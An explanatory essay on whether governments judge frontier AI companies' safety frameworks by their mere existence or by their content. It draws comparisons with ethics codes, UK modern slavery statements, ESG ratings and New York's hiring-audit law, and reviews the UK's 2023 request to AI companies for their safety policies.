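# Whether policymakers judge frontier AI safety frameworks by their existence or by their content

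## What a safety framework contains and four ways to check one

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" models are those at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. The usual concerns are that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, enable a large cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, though they concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

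The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safety frameworks as typically built from "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take a protective measure if a model proves capable of something dangerous. Companies write these commitments themselves. No universal standard sets how much risk is acceptable, so each company also chooses the point at which its commitments take effect.

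The AI company Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Many did so after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), promising to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI calls its framework a Preparedness Framework and NVIDIA calls its own a Frontier AI Risk Assessment, but they are the same kind of document.

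### The usual parts

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve published frameworks. They differ a good deal, but a typical one contains roughly seven elements.

The first is a list of the risks covered. Most lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and often AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind lists five risks, while G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, lists two.

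The next component is thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must act. Some are loosely worded and others are numerical. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. xAI, Elon Musk's company, promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone who can run the benchmark can check whether a model meets xAI's threshold, but meeting it doesn't establish that the model is safe to release, since a model that was dishonest in 49% of test cases would pass.

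Frameworks usually describe how often and at what stage the company will test its models against the thresholds. Seven of the twelve also commit the company to what METR calls full capability elicitation, in which testers try hard to bring out everything a model can do, so that inadequate testing does not make a dangerous model look harmless.

There are two main kinds of safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All twelve include some form of protection on the released product, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers.

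Some frameworks also cover when a company will pause and who decides. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Microsoft, for instance, commits to pausing both if it encounters a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The decision to pause or proceed rests with the chief executive or a delegate at OpenAI, the chief scientist at the Canadian company Cohere, and the board at the Korean company Naver.

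Finally, every framework includes provisions for amending it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, so anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy on a given day must first find out which version was in force.

### Four checks

An existence check establishes only whether a company has published a framework. Anyone can do one in minutes using the company's website. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the documents, works as an existence check, and at one point it listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published nothing. The check still requires some judgement about what counts as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, so METR noted both separately. METR also warns that inclusion in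 the index is not an endorsement of a document's substance.

A coverage check tests whether the framework addresses every topic it was supposed to address. The checker reads the document against a list of topics, which doesn't take long. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered all twelve frameworks, which together came to a little over 100 pages. METR's count of common elements is close to a coverage check, and a careful outsider could repeat most of it in a few days.

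An adequacy check asks whether the thresholds and safeguards in the text are clear enough and strong enough for the risk. (Coverage and adequacy together make up what the rest of these pages call content review.) Clarity and strength call for different skills. A lawyer can spot a promise with no fixed meaning. To judge whether a biological threshold sits in the right place, one has to know something about how people make pathogens and where they get stuck, and Alaga and colleagues point out that expertise of this kind is scarce. They suggest three ways to gather it:

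- a survey, preferably of more than 20 experts;
- a Delphi study, in which experts grade the text, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades;
- an audit, in which the reviewers also see confidential material.

The survey is the cheapest and the audit the slowest.

Checking a framework from its text alone can still take a lot of work. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria. Two researchers did the first scoring, two more reviewed it, and the written reasoning ran to over 100,000 words. They caution that their scores mostly reflect whether a company describes a process, and that judging the quality of the process would require internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform. A reader with only the text can therefore often show that a framework is inadequate, but seldom that it is adequate.

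An adherence check tests whether a company did what it promised in its framework. Public evidence is occasionally enough. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary report on a model's tests and safeguards, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. But most promises concern what happens inside the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence a reviewer might want by depth, from organisation charts and board minutes, to internal reports and approval emails, to staff interviews and direct observation of the work, and finally to test results and system logs. Deeper evidence is more informative but does more damage if it leaks, so companies have a legitimate reason to withhold it.

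*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit would take a few weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors at that level take much of what the company tells them on trust and cannot detect where its practice differs from its documents. An audit that can detect such differences, though only in the areas it examines, takes several months and costs perhaps $1 million or more.

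The distinction between adequacy and adherence appeared early. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the Seoul text, the signatories commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing each. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

### An invented policy and an invented tally

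A company can follow a feeble policy to the letter or break a strong one, so passing one of these last two checks says little about the other. They are linked at one point, though, which is clarity, and an example shows why. The company here is invented, and so is its policy:

> Before releasing a new model, Halden AI will test it for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. If the chief executive finds that the model meaningfully increases the risk of severe harm, the company will apply appropriate safeguards or hold the release. The chief executive may revise this policy, or depart from it where circumstances in the industry make that reasonable, and will post any revision online.

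Halden passes the existence check because the text is on its website. It also passes the coverage check because the text has all seven usual parts: three risks, a threshold ("meaningfully increases the risk of severe harm"), tests, safeguards, a choice between release and delay, a named decision-maker, and a procedure for amendment.

The commitment does poorly on the adequacy check. "Meaningfully" has no measure or baseline, so the increase in risk could be relative to a search engine or to last year's model. "Appropriate" safeguards could be anything. The second sentence contains an escape clause, which is wording that lets a company relax or set aside its own commitment. This clause has no condition that anyone outside the chief executive's office could verify.

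Suppose Halden's new model helps people with no laboratory training complete a third more steps of a difficult protocol in a trial, and Halden releases it. A reviewer doing the adherence check could not find a breach, even with every email and test result. If the chief executive recorded no finding of a meaningful increase, no duty arose. If she did record one, the filter that engineers added the week before was the appropriate safeguard. If there was no filter, a rival's launch that month made a departure reasonable, and the same launch would excuse a skipped test. A clean report would therefore be uninformative.

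Homewood and colleagues expect that a reviewer faced with a vague commitment may have to report that compliance cannot be determined, or that the review may become box-ticking. One of their examples is OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development. Some frameworks also contain escape clauses, including some tied to what competitors do. Vagueness may also be convenient for companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that where nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can release at the speed it likes and still claim safety commitments similar to its competitors'.

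A firmer Halden policy (also invented) might commit the company to hold back any model that helps untrained volunteers complete at least twice as many steps of a named protocol as volunteers with only a search engine. It might also remove the company's power to depart from the text. A reviewer could then use the trial records to check whether a model had reached the threshold. A biologist would still have to judge whether "twice" is strict enough, and might well call it reckless.

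The reported number of companies that pass also depends on the choice of check. In the following tally of ten companies, also invented, each row counts only companies that also passed the checks in the rows above it.

| Check | Companies that pass | Reported "compliance rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Coverage | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Adequacy | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Adherence | 1 of 10 | 10% |

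One of the ten companies published no framework. Three left out a required topic, such as the conditions for a pause. Four covered every topic, but in language like Halden's. Of the remaining two, one released a model before finishing the tests it had promised. A minister could report 90% compliance by counting every company that published a framework, and a critic could report 10% by counting only the one that passed all four checks.

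The bottom row also depends on how officials count companies whose adherence cannot be determined. Nobody can tell whether the four companies with vague texts broke their promises. Suppose reviewers can prove a breach at only one company, the one that moved ahead before completing its tests. An official who treats every published framework as kept until someone proves otherwise would then report 80% adherence instead of 10%. This approach would favor companies with the vaguest texts, because breaches of those texts are the hardest to prove.

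### Who might do the checking

Several public bodies have been able to run these checks. The governments that hosted the summits, Britain first and then South Korea and France, gathered the promises and set the deadline. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. Legislatures can question ministers and pass laws. California's passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. State attorneys general can take companies to court. In November 2026, California's sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California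 Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives frameworks from companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Outside government, watchdog and research groups such as METR and SaferAI collect safety frameworks and in some cases grade them. Specialist newsletters cover AI policy for readers who already follow it closely, while general news outlets reach a wider audience, including legislators.

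It is unclear which of the four checks officials and journalists carried out once the frameworks were published. Officials may have noted that a framework existed and seldom read further, and most journalists may have done the same. Public silence doesn't settle the question, because the Seoul commitments called for companies to share details they could not publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments, and an official who read a framework closely may have had reasons to keep their verdict private.

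## What research on ethics codes and sustainability reports shows about checking documents

Governments were asking companies to publish documents about their own conduct long before anyone wrote a frontier safety framework. Companies have published ethics codes, statements on forced labour, sustainability reports and audits of hiring software. Researchers have since studied how many companies published, how good the documents were and, less often, whether anyone behaved differently. Their findings vary a good deal, partly because many researchers only checked that a document existed.

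### Ethics codes

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 406, which Justia's *Code of ethics for senior financial officers* (2014) reproduces, requires a listed company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why not. A company without a code can therefore comply by giving its reason. The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, wrote the detailed rules.

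In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether codes change behaviour. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm.

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers defined "code" differently. Some meant a list of rules. Others meant a statement of values, which is vague by nature, and some of the second group then found codes ineffective because they were vague. Researchers also had different ideas of what a code was for. Some tested whether codes reduced fraud and others tested whether they improved a company's reputation, and a code could easily do one without the other.

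The measurements were often weak too. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of what went on at work. Managers tend to think well of their own company's code (91% were satisfied with it in a 1980 survey by the Ethics Resource Center), so questionnaires give more favorable results than other methods. Only four studies used more or less objective data. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews (1987) looked at 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against them between 1973 and 1980. She found that codes had a slight effect, too small to be statistically significant. Even that effect is hard to interpret, because a company in legal trouble has more reason to write a code, and regulators may find a company with a code an easier target.

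Most of the studies recorded only whether a company had a code. Valentine and Fleischman, for instance, studied the effect of codes on diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity. Kaptein and Schwartz object that content must matter, since a blank code would carry no message. Some of the evidence they review suggests otherwise. Adams and colleagues compared American workers at companies with and without codes and concluded that having a code mattered more than its content. In an experiment by Clark and Leonard, differences in the design of the code had no statistically significant effect.

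How a company uses its code seems to matter a good deal. The Ethics Resource Center found in 1994 that a code on its own made employees' view of ethics at their workplace worse, while a code backed by training and an ethics office made it better. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, tested whether unethical behaviour was related to the existence of a code, its content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers took it up. Together, these factors explained 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour, but the existence of a code explained very little of it.

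The strongest evidence for codes in the 2008 review comes from Schiphol, the Amsterdam airport. Six months after it introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%, and staff rated the working culture as clearer and more open. Vehicle damage is a good measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. But this was a before-and-after comparison at a single employer, and Kaptein and Schwartz warn that results soon after a code's launch can be too favorable. Kaptein ran the Schiphol study with a colleague, and he has also helped more than 40 companies write codes.

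### Policies on paper

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between what an organisation has adopted and what it does or achieves. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because regulators, funders and the public expect them to, and would see an organisation without them as negligent. The policies earn it legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Where they get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper, lets staff carry on as before and avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap, and this can happen without anyone lying.

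Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another form of decoupling in 2012. A company may carry out its policy faithfully and get no nearer to the policy's purpose, because the prescribed steps have little to do with the result. They thought this was becoming more common. As outsiders monitor companies more closely, companies find it harder to ignore a policy outright, so staff hold the training sessions and fill in the forms.

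An adherence check can catch a company that ignores its policy. Catching a company that diligently follows a useless policy takes an adequacy check.

### Modern slavery statements

Section 54 of Britain's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* currently requires businesses with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a statement every year. The statement must describe the steps the company has taken to keep slavery and trafficking out of its business and supply chains, or say that it has taken none. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it. The Act also lists six optional topics that a statement "may include", such as risk assessment, staff training and how effective the company's efforts have been. According to the Act's official notes, a company need take no action beyond preparing the statement, so one signed sentence saying that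 it had taken no steps would be enough.

The UK government relied on the public to judge whether businesses were doing enough about modern slavery. In the government's *Modern Slavery Bill Factsheet*, Karen Bradley, the minister responsible, predicted that disclosure would harness the influence of consumers and investors. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act* quotes official guidance that left it to consumers, investors and non-governmental organisations to press any business that had not done enough.

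In *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, Young and Gad (2022) examined 100 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, all of which had to publish a modern slavery statement, and scored each on 90 points. The first row below shows how many companies published anything, and the other rows show how many disclosed enough on a topic to be useful.

| What the company published | Share of companies |
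|---|---|
| Any statement | 88% |
| Sufficient detail on policies | 46% |
| Sufficient detail on structure and supply chains | 42% |
| Sufficient detail on due diligence | 39% |
| Sufficient detail on risk assessment | 36% |
| Sufficient detail on training | 26% |
| Sufficient detail on effectiveness | 17% |

An official who counted statements would have reported 88% compliance, but only 17% contained useful information about whether the companies' efforts were working. Only 12% of companies confirmed that they had based decisions on their own performance indicators. Length was a poor guide, since the very long statements often contained a lot of boilerplate. Young and Gad found somewhat fuller reporting than a campaign group had found in 2018, so the statements may have been improving slowly. However, they scored what companies wrote, so a company that does a lot but reports it badly could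 score low, and the scores can't show whether forced labour decreased.

The government could have asked a court to order the missing statements but never has, according to the law firm CMS's *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*. Ministers promised to strengthen the law after a consultation in 2019 (Linklaters, *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties*), and a bill to do so reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026 (Home Office, *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). The bill would make a set of topics compulsory for the first time, require statements to be accurate and allow fines of up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater (Osborne Clarke, *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses*, 2026). It would not require companies to investigate their supply chains. The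 Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner welcomes the stronger requirement and asks for more (*Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief*, 2026). If the bill passes, Britain will have taken more than eleven years to move from checking whether statements exist to checking whether they cover the required topics.

### Sustainability ratings

Investors can buy ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which includes how it treats its workers and the climate. Specialist agencies base these ratings on company disclosures and other data. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and found substantial disagreement. The correlation between two agencies' scores, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation for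 credit ratings is 0.99.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues took all 709 indicators that the agencies used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a final rating, which let them divide the disagreement by cause:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies may both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at the number of court cases.
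- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out.
- Weighting accounted for only 6%. Here the agencies differ on how much each category should matter.

Agreeing on a list of topics would therefore leave more than half of the disagreement in place. Such a list is enough to check whether a document covers each topic, but checking whether it does so adequately depends on measurement. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in the others, which suggests that the agency's general impression of the company influences its scores in individual categories.

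They say the contrast with credit ratings arises because creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and companies report their finances under mature standards. ESG performance depends on values that differ between people, and companies have had wide discretion over what ESG information to report.

It is less clear whether the scores predict anything. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the scores are noisy but contain some signal, especially about stock returns. That is useful to investors, but share prices don't measure emissions or injuries, and the finding doesn't show that companies that disclose more behave better. Berg, Jay and colleagues also oppose standardising the ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate.

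Standard reporting rules for companies might help more than standard ratings, and the European Union had gone further than most in writing them. But in February 2025, when the first companies had only just begun to report under the EU's sustainability reporting directive, the European Commission proposed exempting most of the companies covered, mainly to reduce compliance costs.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

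Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias of certain software that employers use to screen job candidates. Employers must post the audit online and notify applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early attempt to count these audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students looked for them as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices.

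The researchers say that nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. If two employers use an identical program to score applicants, one that gives the score more weight than any other factor must publish an audit, while one that gives it slightly less weight need not, and outsiders can't see the weights. A missing audit could also mean that the employer uses no such software, is still looking for an auditor, has posted the audit somewhere obscure, or has read the results and decided to keep them private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to their follow-up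 questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published audits were suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, because the law sets no minimum ratio and its fines start at $500, whereas a bad ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to sue. If employers with bad results are the least likely to publish, the published audits make hiring software in general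 look better than it is.

City officials had the same difficulty as the students. New York State's Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller said in an announcement carried by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers had disclosed nothing.

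Still, the law changed what some employers did. One told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. The title of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that other employers did the same. No law requires an audit of human recruiters, so it is unknown whether applicants were treated more fairly after these changes.

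### What carries over to AI frameworks

AI safety frameworks are much easier to read through than any of these documents because there are few of them and most are short. One official could read them all in a week, which would be impossible with Britain's modern slavery statements, so lack of time is a poor reason to check only that a framework exists. But there are too few frontier developers for the kind of statistics that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, because nobody can compare hundreds of developers that have frameworks with hundreds that don't.

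The Seoul commitments named their signatories and set a deadline, so anyone could tell if a company had broken its promise by publishing nothing. It is harder to check whether a company has followed its published framework, because the company itself usually decides whether a model has reached a threshold. When no extra safeguards appear, an outsider can't tell whether the model was below the threshold, the tests missed something or the company ignored the result. This is the same problem of null compliance as in New York, and counting documents doesn't resolve it.

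New York's experience also suggests a reason for companies to write vaguely. An employer that posts a bad ratio gives evidence to people who may sue it. Similarly, an AI company that writes down a precise threshold gives a regulator something to hold it to, especially when a law such as SB 53 obliges it to follow its own framework. Stricter checks on adherence could therefore lead companies to write weaker frameworks, unless someone also checks whether the frameworks are adequate.

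The finding that a code's existence may matter more than its content probably doesn't apply to safety frameworks. A company addresses its ethics code to all its employees, who may take the code's existence as a sign that management cares. The most important promises in a safety framework bind the few executives who decide on releases. These executives can often rewrite the framework themselves, and they are unlikely to learn anything from its existence.

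The largest difference is that no one can count the catastrophes a framework has prevented, whereas Schiphol could count damaged vehicles and Mathews could count civil actions. A few years without a catastrophe could equally be due to good safeguards, luck or models that were not yet dangerous. Reviewers can still check intermediate steps, such as whether a company finished its tests before a release. But people who grade frameworks have no equivalent of a loan default to show them that a grade was wrong, and they will probably disagree much as the ESG agencies do, even if they start from the same list of topics.

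Frameworks also change quickly. Kaptein and Schwartz recommend measuring conduct before a company introduces a code and then repeatedly over a long period, but Anthropic has revised its policy so often that the first version would have been replaced before a study of it had results. An annual statement like Britain's would also miss many changes. The SEC's rule on ethics codes deals with this better. Its current text in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules) requires a listed company to disclose when it amends its code for top executives or grants one of them a waiver, and allows it to do so on its website. A similar rule for AI companies would require them to announce each use of an escape clause.

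## October 2023: the British request before the Bletchley summit

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The government left readers to judge the policies, much as it had done with modern slavery statements. The request was part of the preparation for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Donelan opened formal talks in early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and one aim of the summit was to discuss what individual companies should do about safety.

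The UK government wanted each company to cover nine areas. Six came from voluntary commitments that many of the companies had made in July at the White House's urging. The government added misuse prevention, training data control, and "responsible capability scaling", which is now the subject of companies' frontier safety frameworks.

### The replies and the 42 practices

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their replies on Friday 27 October. The UK government released its own paper the same day, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists 42 practices under the nine headings.

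| Area | What it concerns | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Thresholds, safeguards and plans to pause | 7 |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Testing models, including by attacking them | 4 |
| Reporting and information sharing | What governments, users and the public learn about a model | 3 |
| Security controls | Protection against theft and sabotage | 8 |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Ways for outsiders to report flaws | 3 |
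| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and similar labels | 3 |
| Research on AI risks | Safety research and tools for defence | 4 |
| Misuse | Filters, monitoring and withdrawal of models | 6 |
| Data controls and audits | What goes into the training data | 4 |

Some of the practices are demanding. For example, a company's thresholds should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The paper also recommends outside verification that a company carries out its scaling policy. An official could have used the paper for a coverage check and for parts of an adequacy or adherence check.

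The British government deliberately made none of the safety practices in its paper mandatory. It called them a "potential menu", declined to recommend any particular combination, and thought the AI companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. It had also shown the companies the paper before publishing it. The paper's stated purpose was to help others understand and compare the companies' policies.

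### Seven companies or six

Official accounts differ on how many companies took part. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six. A ministerial statement of 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists seven, adding Inflection, a start-up that made a personal chatbot.

The difference arose because Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, three days after the press release but before the summit. Ministers state in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that Donelan wrote to seven companies and that all seven published in time. Inflection may have received its letter later than the others, since MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* describes the company as "a late addition to the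 list".

Inflection's reply has something under all nine headings. The company promises to scale up its models in steps and check that each step is safe, but it gives no thresholds or conditions for pausing development. It says that its security measures compete with the best in the field and that it can't disclose them all. The government counts this reply as one published policy in its total, the same as Anthropic's much more specific one.

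### What ministers said about the policies

In its press release, the UK government treated publication as the achievement. Donelan welcomed it, saying that openness increases public trust, which leads more people to use AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, called greater transparency "a first step towards providing assurance" that companies were acting responsibly. Donelan described the day as "the start of the conversation", and a note to editors said that the 42 practices were not government policy that anyone had to enact.

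The press release does not state what any of the six companies had promised, only that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. On that date Anthropic was the only one of the six with a published scaling policy, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs. They may well have been working from internal drafts, but nobody outside the companies could have confirmed it.

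Ministers came closer to judging content at the summit itself, where Donelan chaired a session on how companies should scale responsibly. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the companies were making significant progress, but their policies had to evolve further in "months, not years". The summary also describes company policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards. This is fairly critical, but it covers the companies as a group and doesn't identify which of them fell short or where. The government also published it as a record of the discussion, not as its own policy.

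The ministerial statement a week later was milder. It said ministers were "pleased to see" the seven policies, which would allow public scrutiny. It also described the companies as responding to the government's paper, although they had published at Donelan's request, six of them on the same day as the paper.

In December Donelan told MPs that the government had issued its paper so that people could "compare and contrast" the companies' policies and push companies towards the best of them (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). She had also called on every company to adopt responsible capability scaling as a minimum. She didn't say whether her department had made the comparison, and no MP asked about that or about what was in the policies. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, was sceptical when she told him how keen the companies were to engage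 with public policy, but he worried that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones.

The UK government's February 2024 response was its fullest statement on AI regulation up to then. In the passage on voluntary measures, the government says that all seven companies published policies and that this has increased transparency. It promises to encourage better policies and to update the list of practices by the end of the year, but it doesn't compare any company's policy with the list.

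No minister or official compared the policies with the 42 practices in any of these statements, or mentioned that anyone in government had. It is quite possible that someone did so privately. Donelan's department had around 120 people in dedicated AI teams by December, and her call for every company to adopt a scaling policy suggests that somebody had noticed how few had one.

### The AI Safety Institute

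Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the day before the companies published their safety policies, and the UK government launched it at the summit. It grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, and Hogarth stayed on to lead it. According to the press release, AISI's job was to continue the discussion about safety policies.

The institute's formal functions were to test advanced models, do safety research and share information with other governments and researchers. The UK government said the institute "is not a regulator" and would not certify any model as safe, because the available tests might not justify that conclusion. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer. By December it had tested some existing models and was waiting for the next generation, which companies had agreed at the summit to submit for testing before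 release.

The institute's testing was a serious attempt to establish the facts behind the documents, and in some ways it was better than reading them. A test can show that a model is good at hacking, which its developer's policy can't. But the test doesn't show what the developer has promised to do about it or whether that promise would be enough, and none of the institute's three functions included finding out either.

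### Fifteen reviewers and 84 points

Outside researchers compared the policies with the practices and published their results before the summit had ended. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, hosted the review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen people with backgrounds in AI research, regulation, security and forecasting gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it did not meet, up to a maximum of 84. At least two people scored or checked every item.

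| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data: it answered as if the question concerned only users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Scaling: its policy was still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Scaling: it referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling: its policy was unpublished, with thresholds and plans to pause unclear |
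| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting: no model cards and no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, and prevention of misuse |

No company met the practice of letting outsiders examine its training data, and none had adequately prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but the reviewers suspected that this item on the government's list was too broad.

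The scores are less precise than they look. On an 84-point scale, the gap between Microsoft's 75% and OpenAI's 74% is about one point, or a single practice moving from "maybe" to "meets". A bigger problem is that all practices are weighted equally, so exploring a database of AI-generated content counts for as much as preparing to pause development. The seven scaling practices account for only a sixth of the points. A company that ignored all seven but met every other practice would have scored 83%, higher than Anthropic.

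The reviewers were also scoring what companies had written. Anthropic lost marks for misreading a question, which doesn't show how it handles its training data. Meta's low score is partly due to its decision to release model weights for anyone to download. Officials had in mind companies that keep their models on their own servers when they wrote the section on misuse, and the UK government concedes there that many of the section's methods are unavailable to a company like Meta. The lost marks reflect real protections that Meta could not offer, so a more thorough document would not have recovered all of them.

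Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also held companies to a standard that the government had declined to set. They describe the 42 practices as things that companies "should be following", whereas the government had offered a menu and had said in its press release that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist. The researchers were open about having worked fast, and they invited criticism and posted their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores.

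Their most useful finding is that five of the six companies had not published a scaling policy, though that was the first item on the government's list. The finding doesn't depend on the weights, anyone could verify it, and it was more informative than the news that six companies had replied.

### The critique from MIRI

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, reviewed the request and the replies. He thought most of the request was reasonable but that it left out important things, above all independent assessments of how much risk each company was creating. He suggested that panels of actuaries estimate this risk as insurers do, so that the public would not have to take each company's word for it.

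Soares also objected to the assumptions behind the request. The term "responsible capability scaling" implies that companies will keep building more powerful models unless something stops them. Soares wanted the opposite default, in which a company has to show why it needs to go further. Similarly, a plan to identify and address emerging risks depends on companies being able to fix the problems they find. He also raised a question that the request did not address: what governments would do if a leading company concluded that it could not safely continue while smaller groups were not far behind.

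Judging the replies, Soares wrote that he would give every company an F, though some "a much higher F grade than others". His colleague Matthew Gray had read the policies more closely. By MIRI's account, Soares, Gray and the Cambridge reviewers all ranked Anthropic first or level with OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta last, but they disagreed about the middle. The Cambridge reviewers gave Google DeepMind and Microsoft the same score, whereas Gray put DeepMind far ahead. He pointed out that DeepMind discussed the possibility that a model could help someone make a bioweapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes of any kind. A company can evidently cover many of the recommended practices without discussing the dangers that are the main reason for them.

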